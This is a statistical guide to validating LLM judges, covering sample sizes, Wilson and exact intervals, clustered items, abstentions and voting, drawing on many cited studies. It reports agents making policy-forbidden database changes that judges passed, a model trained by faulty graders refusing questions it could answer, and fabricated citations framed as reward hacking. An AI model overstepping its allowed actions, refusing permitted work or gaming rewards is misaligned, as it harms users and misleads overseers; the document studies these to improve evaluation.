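Here p is our best guess at the rate, d is the margin of error we can accept on either side, and n is the number of items in the class that the rate describes. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. To measure a C near 10% to within 5 percentage points, we need 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9/0.05² = 138.3, which rounds up to 139 unacceptable items. If π is 10%, we need to label about 1,390 random items to find that many.

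| Expected C | Margin | Unacceptable items | Random items if π is 10% | Random items if π is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | ±5 points | 139 | 1,390 | 13,900 |
| 10% | ±3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 |
| 20% | ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| 40% | ±10 points | 93 | 930 | 9,300 |
| 40% | ±5 points | 369 | 3,690 | 36,900 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many items. If we have no estimate of C, we can use a p of 50%, which gives the largest n, 385 for a margin of 5 percentage points. W rarely determines the size of a random sample. For example, the 1,390 items in the first row include about 1,250 acceptable ones, which is enough to measure a W near 3% to within 1 percentage point.

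The number of unacceptable items in a random sample also varies by chance, so a sample of 1,390 could easily contain 120 or 160 of them instead of 139. A simple solution is to label items in random order until there are 139 unacceptable ones. This doesn't bias C, because the stopping point depends only on the human labels. Stopping as soon as the measured C looks low enough would bias it.

The number of labelled items needed rises quickly as unacceptable items become rarer. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested LLMs as validators of BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences that differ in grammaticality. The validators agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs but caught only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones, so C was between 80% and 91%. Only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so finding 139 faulty pairs would take about 2,500 random pairs.

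The formula applies separately to each rate in a report. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked its judge on 200 human-labelled responses and notes that most harm categories contain too few of these for reliable per-category estimates. If 100 unacceptable responses were spread evenly over ten categories, each category's C would be estimated from ten items.

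### Intervals for small counts

The planning formula comes from the normal interval, which is the measured rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This interval works well enough for planning, but it fails when a check finds few errors. For 1 error in 50 items, it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%. For no errors in 50, it runs from 0% to 0%, as if the check had proved the judge perfect. A judge with a true C of 2% has a 36% chance of making no errors on 50 unacceptable items, so the nominal 95% interval would miss the true value more than a third of the time.

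The normal interval fails because it calculates the standard error from the measured rate. If the measured rate is low by luck, the standard error is too small as well. The Wilson interval avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate, and it contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors from the measured one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

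The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution directly. The 95% interval excludes a possible rate if, at that rate, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of a count as low as the observed one or lower, or less than a 2.5% chance of a count as high or higher. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so it tends to be slightly wider than necessary.

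| Errors on 50 unacceptable items | Measured C | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 | 2% | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.7% to 18.3% | 4.3% to 21.4% | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 20 | 40% | 26.4% to 53.6% | 27.6% to 53.8% | 26.4% to 54.8% |

Five errors in 50 items are compatible with a C from about 4% to 21%. The Wilson interval is a sensible default, but the exact interval is better when someone needs guaranteed coverage.

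A sample too small to confirm that labels are accurate can still reveal a serious problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automatic verifier, followed by an LLM judge, to decide whether citations written by language models were real. The first validation gave 96% agreement with human labels, but the paper notes that a judge calling every citation real could have scored just as well. The researchers then labelled 150 more citations, including extra fabricated ones. When the judge overruled the verifier and called a citation real, it was right 43 times out of 45, with an interval of 85% to 99%. But among citations that the verifier had called real and the judge had never examined, only 12 of 20 were correct. Although the interval for that group is wide, from 39% to 78%, even its upper end is far below 96%. Because of this result, the researchers ran the judge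 again to correct the problem.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) is a good model for reporting because it gives a count and an interval for each class. It used LLM judges to find coding tasks whose automatic tests reject valid solutions. On the test split, a panel of two judges caught 100 of 112 faulty tasks and wrongly flagged 4 of 94 others, so C is 11% (6% to 18%) and W is 4% (2% to 10%). With 112 unacceptable items, the interval for C is about as wide as the planning formula predicts.

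In the same results, the panel's miss rate differed between the two earlier human audits that supplied the faulty tasks. The panel missed 2 of 67 from one audit (3%) but 10 of 45 from the other (22%). As with planted failures, the overall 11% applies only to this mixture of tasks, however narrow the interval.

### When the judge makes no errors

If a judge's true rate is C, its chance of making no errors on n unacceptable items is (1 − C)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for C gives the exact upper bound, at one-sided 95% confidence:

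C = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Except in very small samples, this bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. With no errors in 50 items, the bound is 5.8%. The 7.1% in the earlier table is higher because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side.

We can also work backwards from a given claim to find how many unacceptable items are needed to support it. More are needed if the check allows one or two errors.

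| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | No errors allowed | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is below 5% | 59 items | 93 items | 124 items |
| C is below 1% | 299 items | 473 items | 628 items |

We have to fix the number of allowed errors in advance. Suppose we plan for 59 items with no errors, find one error, and then extend the sample to 93 items, allowing that one error. A judge with a C of exactly 5% would then pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

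A judge whose true C is below 5% can still fail a check that requires 59 items with no errors. A judge with a true C of 2% would make at least one error in 70% of such checks. Someone who expects a C of 2% and wants to show that it is below 5% would do better with a larger sample that allows a few errors.

For merge conflicts, Shen found no wrong acceptances among 111 unacceptable resolutions, which puts the upper bound on C at 2.7%. Shen also tested a "standalone-valid" judge on a smaller blind sample. It was right on 85% of the 20 cases that count towards its accuracy. Only four cases were unacceptable, and the judge accepted two of them, so the exact interval for its C runs from 7% to 93%.

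The bound applies only if the unacceptable items are a random sample of all unacceptable items. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* doesn't meet this condition, because it sampled equal numbers of claims that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted and rejected. Gemini missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that one annotator found, which would suggest a C below 6.3% if those claims were a random sample. The annotator found no errors among the sample's accepted claims, but there were only about 50 of them, so up to 5.8% of all acceptances could still be wrong. If Gemini rejected only 10% of all claims, C could be as high as 37%.

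### Fifty agreements in fifty

Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, tested AI assistants on 110 questions about the EU AI Act. GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer met a list of correctness criteria and had a suitable tone. A human reviewer checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with all of them, which the paper calls excellent calibration.

If the sample had been random, 50 agreements in 50 would still be consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 6%. But the researchers drew only 24 of the judgements at random from all judgements. They chose the other 26 as "informative", because the judge had marked a criterion as failed or had given different verdicts when run three times. Of these 26, 24 were rejections, and the reviewer confirmed them all. The remaining two had inconsistent verdicts and entered the sample as passes.

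Those 24 rejections are good evidence that the judge rarely marks a criterion as failed by mistake. Like Gemini's rejections, they can't be used to estimate C, so applying the rule of three to them would not show that C is below 12%.

The evidence on wrong acceptances comes mainly from the 24 random judgements. Fourteen of these concerned tone, which nearly every answer passed, leaving at most 10 acceptances on correctness. Ten acceptances without an error leave up to 26% of acceptances possibly wrong. Averaging the published scores shows that the judge passed about 89% of the correctness criteria. If it rejected the other 11% correctly, C could be as high as

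(0.89 × 0.26)/(0.89 × 0.26 + 0.11),

or about 68%. Nothing in the results suggests that C is actually that high, and the sampling made sense for finding disputable rejections. But a perfect score on 50 items barely limits the rate at which this judge accepts wrong answers. Virgolin and colleagues also point out that the score depended partly on luck. In each of the two inconsistent cases, one of the judge's three runs had returned a fail. If those runs had entered the sample, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

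### Are 100 labels enough?

A common rule of thumb is to label about 100 items, split evenly between two groups. How precisely this estimates C depends on which groups are used. For the judge in the running example, where C is 40% and π is 10%, the precision differs greatly between the three obvious ways to choose 100 items.

| How the 100 items are chosen | Unacceptable items among them | Typical error of C |
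|---|---|---|
| At random | About 10 | 15 points |
| 50 from each class by human label | 50 | 7 points |
| 50 from each class by the judge's verdict, then weighted | About 37 | 16 points |

Fifty items per human label are enough to rule out a very poor judge, but not to separate a good judge from a mediocre one. If a judge accepts 20 of 50 items that humans rejected, the 95% confidence interval for its wrong-acceptance rate (C) starts above 27%. Three errors in 50 give an interval of 2% to 16%, which overlaps substantially with the interval of 7% to 26% for seven errors.

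Splitting the sample by the judge's verdict is no better for C than sampling at random, as with the earlier sample of 400. *KEEP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that shorten a text while keeping its evidence, chose its validation items by verdict. In two of its three settings, the researchers checked 50 decisions that the judge had marked "yes" and 50 marked "no". Agreement was 95%, 91% and 93% in the three settings. The intervals for the highest and lowest figures, 89% to 98% and 84% to 95%, overlap so much that the ranking of the settings could easily be due to chance.

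*CheckerBench* (2026) shows that 100 items can tell us little about C even when agreement is high. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can write programs that scan code for security flaws. Claude Opus 5 judged the agents' work, and three people independently labelled samples of 100 items. Four of the six samples involve accept or reject decisions, and the paper gives all four cells for each, so we can calculate C and a Wilson interval.

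| Sample of 100 | Raw agreement | Unacceptable items | Wrongly accepted | C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92% | 28 | 3 | 11% | 4% to 27% |
| Second | 95% | 22 | 3 | 14% | 5% to 33% |
| Third | 89% | 37 | 7 | 19% | 9% to 34% |
| Fourth | 92% | 32 | 5 | 16% | 7% to 32% |

The second sample has the highest agreement but not the lowest measured C. None of the four samples is enough to rule out that the judge accepts a quarter of unacceptable work. A hundred labels are a sensible first round, because that is enough to find misread criteria and very poor judges without much labelling. The final estimate of C usually needs more labels. Correcting a reported pass rate is a separate calculation with its own label requirements.

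### Comparing two judges on the same items

Two judges, or two prompts for the same judge, should be tested on the same labelled items. McNemar's test then compares them using only the items that exactly one of them gets right. If the judges were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test calculates the probability that the same number of fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as these items did.

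Suppose judge A wrongly accepts 15 of 100 unacceptable items and judge B wrongly accepts 8 of the same 100. The result of comparing them depends on how much their errors overlap.

| | Errors mostly shared | Errors mostly separate |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 7 | 3 |
| Only A accepts | 8 | 12 |
| Only B accepts | 1 | 5 |
| Exact McNemar p-value | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference this large if the judges were equally good. The two columns have identical error rates, but only the first gives reasonable evidence that B is better. If we had tested the judges on separate samples of 100 items each, the p-value would have been about 0.12. A comparison of two judges should therefore report how many items only A got right and how many only B got right. With fewer than six such items in total, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if the same judge got them all right.

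When run on all items, the test compares the judges' overall accuracy, which mixes C and W. Running it separately on the unacceptable and acceptable items shows whether one judge is better at catching bad items, keeping good ones, or both.

*Our Own Jev* (2026) used the exact test to compare trained judges with an untrained model. The researchers had set aside 200 sessions for testing, but 56 overlapped with the training data. On the remaining 144, both trained judges still beat the untrained model on all three questions (p ≤ 0.017). The differences between judges built on different underlying models were not significant (p ≥ 0.45).

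A result like that last one does not show that the judges are equally good. Suppose exactly one of two judges is correct on 20 of 144 sessions. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if the split is at least 15 to 5, a difference in accuracy of about 7 percentage points. A test on 144 sessions could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 points.

The overlapping sessions were also easier. The untrained model had never seen any of them, yet on one question it scored 84% on the overlapping sessions and 68% on the others. Removing the overlapping sessions lowered the trained judges' accuracy by 1.5 to 3.8 points, partly because the remaining sessions were harder.

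### Related items count for less

The formulas so far assume that errors on different items are independent, which is often false. Ten answers to the same prompt may all contain the same misleading claim, and a judge that misreads a document may get several criteria wrong at once. Such items form a cluster, and each additional item from a cluster adds less information than one from outside it.

A common approximation for the effective sample size is

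n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the average number of items per cluster and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. Suppose we label three criteria in each of 100 documents. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 verdicts are worth only 150 independent ones. For C, we should count only the unacceptable verdicts when working out n and m. Running the judge three times on the same 50 items likewise doesn't turn them into 150 items.

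*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of harmful social behaviour by chatbots, such as flattery or posing as a person. It has 3,147 checks for 969 user messages, or about three checks per reply. Suppose people validate the judge on 90 of these checks. If they use every check from 28 replies, and the correlation between checks on the same reply (ρ) is 0.3, the 90 checks give about as much information as 54 independent ones. Taking one check from each of 90 replies avoids this loss.

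Having six annotators read the same 90 checks would make the labels more reliable, but the sample size would still be 90, not 540. The benchmark also covers nine requirements, so an even split would give each one ten checks, perhaps five of them violations. A judge that caught all five could still have a C of 45% on that requirement.

The cluster bootstrap takes these correlations into account without requiring us to know ρ:

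1. Draw documents at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. Some documents will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the labelled verdicts for each document drawn, and calculate C and W.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each rate is its confidence interval.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend resampling whole items, because resampling individual verdicts understates the uncertainty when errors within an item are correlated. They add that the resampling should match the reported figure. For example, if the figure is an average over separate criteria, the criteria should be the clusters.

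The bootstrap fails when the judge has made no errors, because every resample also has none and the interval is again 0% to 0%. A cautious alternative is to apply the rule of three to the number of documents. With no errors in 120 unacceptable verdicts from 30 documents, the upper bound on the error rate is then 9.5%, instead of the 2.5% obtained by counting verdicts.

Ignoring clusters can lead to a wrong decision about how much work to give a judge. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Ni (2026) studied judges that decide the cases they are confident about and leave the rest to people, aiming to certify that the error rate on the judge's own decisions stays below a chosen limit. Many agents had attempted the same tasks, so their runs were correlated. Treating the runs as independent could certify the judge to decide 98% of them, yet the error rate exceeded the limit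 in 17.5% of resamples of the tasks. Certificates based on resampling by task held in every situation Ni tested. Methods with stricter guarantees for clustered data certified nothing at realistic numbers of tasks.

### When few items have two human labels

In many checks, most items get one human label and a small overlap set gets two. The size of the overlap set then limits how precisely the judge's agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other, however many items have one label.

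Suppose two reviewers would agree on 88% of items in the long run, and the judge agrees with a reviewer on 85%. If only 30 items have labels from two reviewers, there is a 29% chance that the reviewers' measured agreement will fall below 85%, which would make the judge look better than a second human reviewer. With 150 such items, the chance is about 13%. These figures treat the judge's 85% as exact. If it is uncertain too, the risk of a wrong ranking is somewhat different.

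In published studies, the set of items labelled by more than one person is often small. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* reports 87.8% agreement between its annotators on 49 claims, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 94%. That interval is too wide to show whether the judges agreed with people more or less than people agreed with each other.

In *Beyond Social Pressure*, only 30 of the 152 labelled items had two human labels. If the two classes were about equally common, the 95% interval for the human kappa of 0.395 would run from roughly 0.07 to 0.72, so 30 items are too few to show that the judge's slightly higher kappa reflects a real difference.

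SnipVote's *LLM Judge Validation Under Sparse Overlap* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a research paper, links a small overlap to wrong decisions about deploying a judge and to choosing the wrong judge from several candidates. It also suggests choosing the overlap items from informative groups instead of entirely at random. This is consistent with the earlier example in which a second reviewer rechecked only the first reviewer's rejections, since mistakes among those rejections distort C most. If the overlap favours some groups, human agreement needs the same weighting as any other figure from an uneven sample.

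It matters much less whether the same people label all the items. *AltRA-Test* ran simulations in which each annotator labelled anywhere from one item to the full set, and the test's results hardly changed. So a project with many reviewers who each have little time can still produce a useful overlap if more than one reviewer labels each of enough items.

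## Running the judge and filling in the table

C and W describe one combination of model version, prompt, cut-off and way of preparing the input. All of these have to be final before the judge reads the test set. The steps are:

1. Divide the labelled items into a tuning set and a test set. Items from the same document or prompt belong in the same set.
2. Adjust the prompt, the model and any cut-off on the tuning set, then fix them. Record the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a general name.
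3. Run the judge once on every test item, in the same way as it will run in use.
4. Save the exact input, the full output and the verdict for each item.
5. Count the four cells and the items without a verdict, then calculate C and W.
6. Read every disagreement between the judge and the human labels.

Reading the disagreements reveals problems that the counts can't show. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) studied AI agents that handle requests from airline and retail customers. In some runs, an LLM had to approve each change to the customer database before the agent made it. This judge rejected one valid order change five times, mostly because nothing it saw confirmed the order's status. The status was at character 950 of a database record, but the program that prepared the judge's input kept only the first 800 characters of each message, so no change to the judge's instructions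 would have fixed the problem.

Some disagreements will turn out to be human mistakes, but correcting only those labels would favour the judge, for the reasons given earlier. If the disagreements lead to a revised prompt, the old test items become tuning items, and the revised prompt needs new test items.

### Why tuning on the test set flatters the judge

Suppose we try 20 prompts on the same 50 unacceptable items, and every prompt has a true C of 20%. Each will make 10 errors on average, but some will make fewer by chance. If the prompts err independently, the best of the 20 will make only about 5 errors on average, so we would report a C of 10%. On new items, its C would be about 20%. Prompts for the same model usually share many errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

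Choosing the prompt with the fewest errors of both kinds makes both C and W look better than they are. The same happens if we keep editing a single prompt to fix particular test items, or if we copy test items into it as worked examples.

The cut-off needs the same care because it can greatly change both rates. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges that return a probability that a short factual answer is correct. The table shows results for one of these judges, Qwen3.5-9B, on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. The reference is an answer key plus an audit by a stronger model, which human annotators agreed with on 93% of the answers they could settle.

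| Accept if the probability is above | C | W |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 49% | 13% |
| 0.798 | 18% | 26% |
| 0.940 | 6% | 42% |
| 0.982 | 2% | 56% |

Changing the prompt's wording had much less effect. When told to accept only answers it was certain were fully correct, the judge rejected 12.6% of the answers that matched the key, compared with 11.2% under the standard prompt. Someone who wants a stricter judge may therefore need to move the cut-off, and should use the tuning set to choose the new one.

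### After a change of model or prompt

A new judge model can agree with the old one on most items and still have very different error rates. *ARE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI research agents, compared 9,874 pass or fail verdicts from two judges, DeepSeek and Qwen. They agreed on 92.8%, but Qwen passed 648 items that DeepSeek failed, while DeepSeek passed only 67 that Qwen failed.

There were no human labels to show which judge was right. If DeepSeek's verdicts were all correct, replacing it with Qwen would raise C from 0% to 37% (648 of 1,764). If Qwen's were all correct, DeepSeek's W would be 7.5% (648 of 8,691). *ARE-bench* concludes that changing the judge preserves most verdicts and the ranking of the agents. C can still change a lot when both are preserved.

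An unchanged overall score doesn't show that a new prompt is equivalent to the old one. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight versions of the instructions, running each version twice. The share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher with criteria that prioritized accuracy than with a simple rerun, but the overall score barely changed because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

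*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of 880 items, likewise found that rewording a request lowered agreement on all four of its tasks across 25 judges. It recommends comparing that drop with how often the judge disagrees with itself when the request is unchanged.

A small addition to the prompt can change a judge's decisions, especially when the model is small. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models decide ten times whether each answer matched a reference answer. One version of the prompt also asked for a difficulty rating. Adding this request changed the number of acceptances out of ten by more than two on 1.2% and 2.0% of items for the two largest models, and on 22.1% and 20.8% for the two smallest.

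When we change the judge, we can run it on the same test items and fill in a new table without collecting new human labels. But if we compare many versions this way and keep the best one, the test set gradually becomes a tuning set.

### Items without a verdict

A judge may return neither "accept" nor "reject". It may abstain because the item lacks necessary information, refuse to answer, or write something that the program can't read as a verdict. If the final verdict combines an even number of runs, the runs may also split evenly.

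How often a judge fails to give a readable verdict depends on the model. In Zhang and Martinez's study, 94.2% of 52,500 outputs contained a readable verdict, but the smallest model, with one billion parameters, failed to give one 23% of the time. When the prompt also asked for a difficulty rating, that model gave at least three readable verdicts out of ten on only 131 of 250 items. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 failed to give a usable label for only 43 of 572,688 outputs, too few to affect any result.

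There are three common ways to handle these items. Suppose a judge produces the following verdicts on 1,000 items:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans: acceptable** | 850 | 20 | 30 | 900 |
| **Humans: unacceptable** | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

The three methods give different results from the same counts:

| Method | C | W | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
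| Exclude them | 30/80 = 37.5% | 20/870 = 2.3% | 94.7% |
| Count them as rejections | 30/100 = 30% | 50/900 = 5.6% | 92.0% |
| Keep a third class | 30% accepted, 20% no verdict | 2.2% rejected, 3.3% no verdict | 90.0% |

Excluding the 50 items gives the highest agreement but, as with disputed human labels, may leave out the hardest cases. In this example, the judge gave no verdict on 20% of the unacceptable items and only 3.3% of the acceptable ones, so the missing verdicts are clearly not a random sample.

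How to count these items depends on what the pipeline does with them. If a filter discards anything without a clear "accept", they count as rejections. If they go to a human reviewer, a third class is better because it shows how much work the reviewer will receive. Some pipelines let an item through when the judge fails, in which case the 20 undecided bad items count as wrong acceptances and C is 50%.

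Rao and Callison-Burch make the same point about agreement statistics, which measure different things under each method. They recommend naming the method beside every figure and reporting how often the judge abstained. A kappa of 0.7 with 5% abstentions is not comparable to one with 40%. They add that a change in the abstention rate is often the first visible sign of an unstable prompt or a change in the incoming items.

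Saving every verdict makes it easy to check how much the scoring rules affect the results. Im ran the judge twice on each episode, counting ties as passes and unreadable output as fails. Treating ties as fails, or using only the first run, changed agreement with the human labels by at most 1.8 percentage points. Zhang and Martinez recalculated C + W with unreadable outputs counted as acceptances, counted as rejections, and excluded. C + W changed by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven models.

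### A judge can repeat itself and still be wrong

A judge's repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict when it rereads an item, and its accuracy is how often its verdicts are right. Im's study shows how much the two can differ.

Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a database of bookings or orders. The benchmark checks whether the agent took the required actions and left the database in the correct final state. Companies usually have no such answer key for real conversations, so they give the transcript to an LLM judge instead. Im applied both the benchmark's check and an LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, to 2,160 conversations.

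The judge repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of the conversations but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark failed. With the benchmark as the reference, C is 92% (the judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed) and W is 1.5% (the judge failed 17 of the 1,153 that the benchmark passed).

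Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing either result. They confirmed that in 11 of these, the agent had made a change the company's policy did not allow, such as cancelling an ineligible booking. The judge passed all 11 when it read a shortened transcript, 10 when it read the full one, and all 11 when its prompt also included the policy. The conversations were polite and ended smoothly, which may explain why the judge passed them.

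Im then tried stronger judges with the full transcript. The next table gives C and W, calculated from the published error shares, for whether the agent handled the request correctly. The last row is a simple rule that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred.

| Judge | C | W | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 |
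| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0% | 74% | 0 |
| Simple rule | 50% | 3% | 0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better at finding failures, but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. Adding the policy to its prompt brought that number to zero but made the judge far too strict, and it failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered entirely correct. The policy changed both error rates so much that measuring the judge without it would have been useless.

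The simple rule's perfect score on the 11 cases is unsurprising, because the rule checks for the same condition that defines those cases, a change where the task called for none. Someone must specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, and the rule doesn't check whether an expected change was the right one. It is still a useful addition to an LLM judge, because it reliably catches a serious fault that the judges often missed.

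### What repeated runs and votes can fix

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random errors, but not errors the judge makes every time. Consider two judges that both have a C of 30% on a single run. The first has a 30% chance of accepting each unacceptable item on each run. Taking the majority verdict lowers its C to 16% with five runs and 10% with nine. The second always accepts the same 30% of unacceptable items and always rejects the others, so its C stays at 30% however often we run it.

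Voting can even make an error more likely. If a judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular bad item, the majority of five runs will accept it 68% of the time.

Real judges seem to be closer to the second kind. On the balanced part of their benchmark, Zhang and Martinez found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between repeated verdicts on the same item. Ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, by the formula used for clustered items. At a correlation of ρ, even unlimited runs would be equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent verdicts, which is two when ρ is 0.5.

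They simulated how this affects voting, using a judge with a C of 15% and a W of 10% on a single run. In the simulation, 30% of the items were acceptable.

| Correlation between runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a majority vote of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 86.5% | 92.7% |
| 0.50 | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| 0.75 | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| 0.90 | 86.5% | 86.5% |

Repeated runs are also a poor substitute for human labels for estimating error rates. A standard statistical model estimates C and W from how often the runs differ, assuming that runs err independently. In Zhang and Martinez's tests, its 95% intervals for C missed the value from human labels in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. It also underestimated C + W every time, because it treated consistent mistakes as correct verdicts. Their improved model allows for correlated errors, and its intervals contained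 the value of C from human labels in 90% of cases on the balanced items, but they were about 53 percentage points wide on average.

As with the 14 judges of programming feedback, a vote among different models doesn't remove errors that most of them share. Yue and Vance compared four strict judges from different developers. Of the correct answers that one judge rejected on one dataset, at least two of the other three also rejected 76% to 88%. (Whether a panel matches human reviewers is a separate question for the next section.)

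The test should run the judge on each item as many times as it will run in practice. If the judge will run once per item, C and W should come from one run, even if a majority vote over several runs would make fewer errors. A second pass over the test set is still useful for measuring repeatability, as long as we don't report whichever pass had fewer errors.

### Breaking down C and W

An overall C can combine faults that the judge nearly always catches with others that it nearly always misses. Suppose people mark the type of fault in each of the 100 unacceptable items in the running example:

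| Fault | Unacceptable items | Wrongly accepted | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Reversed logic | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Overstated claim | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Missing qualification | 25 | 21 | 84% |
| **All** | **100** | **40** | **40%** |

This judge is good at detecting invented facts but rarely detects missing qualifications. As with planted failures, the overall C depends on the mix of faults, so it would rise if missing qualifications became more common. Each row contains few items, so its interval is much wider than the one for the total.

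These four faults come from *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), in which Li, Liu and colleagues had seven judges choose between a correct answer and a version with one planted fault. They also measured whether the judges still chose correctly after a rewrite in a more polished style, after padding made the faulty answer about twice as long, and after the two answers swapped places. An eighth measure covered the quality of the judges' explanations.

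On 245 hard items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy. It chose correctly on 92.4% of items with an invented fact, but on only 59.2% of those with a missing qualification, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 70.5%. The researchers had selected these items because at least one of the seven judges had got them wrong, so they repeated the comparison on 139 items chosen independently of the judges' errors. On missing qualifications, the two Claude models then scored 36.7% and 33.3%, so most of the difference between them disappeared.

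In this second set, Llama 3.3 70B (56.7%) and GPT-4o mini (51.7%) scored highest on missing qualifications, though both were among the three worst judges overall. Li and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy doesn't predict sensitivity to omissions. That seems right, but random guessing would score 50% on this task, and there were only 30 such items. These two models may have been guessing, while the judges that were stronger overall tended to prefer the answer with something missing.

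Accuracy at choosing between two answers can't be converted into C and W, but the same breakdown works for accept or reject decisions:

- **Fault type** applies only to C, because acceptable items have no disqualifying fault.
- **Item type, length and source model** apply to both rates, which we calculate separately for each group.
- **Style and padding** need two versions of the same item, with the same human label. If the judge rejects a faulty answer but accepts a padded version of it, length has affected the verdict.
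- **Position** matters only if the judge sees several items at once.

Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing LLM judges helps with choosing the groups. In *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Lagonsin (2026) reports Google's warning that judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar or formatting, and change their verdicts when the options appear in a different order. They can also miss incorrect or unsafe outputs and give higher scores to answers from related models. To check for this last problem, we can compare C on answers from the judge's own model family with C on answers from other models. If the related model also makes more subtle mistakes, its higher C may not be favouritism, so the comparison should use answers with similar faults.

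We should choose the main groups before looking at the test results. With enough groups, one will look bad by chance, so if we notice a pattern only afterwards, we should check it on new items. Li and colleagues also advise repeating the breakdown whenever the judge model changes.

### When the verdicts train another model

Two judges with the same C and W can have very different effects if their verdicts serve as rewards in training. Yue and Vance trained two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know".

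The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly. One strict judge rejected its answers to 11 of them. The researchers then tested Llama on former-state capitals that had not appeared in training. It refused to answer 98% of the questions it had answered correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

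To separate the effect of which questions a grader gets wrong from the effect of how many, the researchers built graders that wrongly rejected about the same number of correct answers and accepted wrong answers at the same rate. The graders differed only in which questions had their correct answers rejected. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Where the wrong rejections fell | Former-state capitals refused | Present-day capitals refused |
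|---|---|---|
| On whole categories other than capitals | 0% | 0% |
| Scattered over all questions | 95% | 60% |
| Where a real judge, Mistral-Nemo, had placed them | 96% | 5% |

With a more lenient grader, 12 wrong rejections were enough to make Llama refuse most new questions about former-state capitals. Of the 646 training questions that Llama could answer correctly, the grader wrongly rejected the answers to 186 in one case and 198 in the other, and the 12 extra questions were the ones about former-state capitals. W rose only from 29% to 31% and the rate of wrong acceptances stayed the same, but the share of new former-state capitals that Llama refused rose from 5% to 90%. Llama said "I don't know" to 8% of ordinary test questions in the first case and 6% in the second, so its overall refusal rate did not reveal this change.

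Wrong acceptances spread much less. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model usually learned it for that question only, and about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A lenient judge still did harm, because the model never learned to say "I don't know". With one such judge, Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

A majority vote of five judges did not stop the two trained models from refusing questions about former-state capitals either. The models refused 85% and 95% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, because the judges rejected the same answers.

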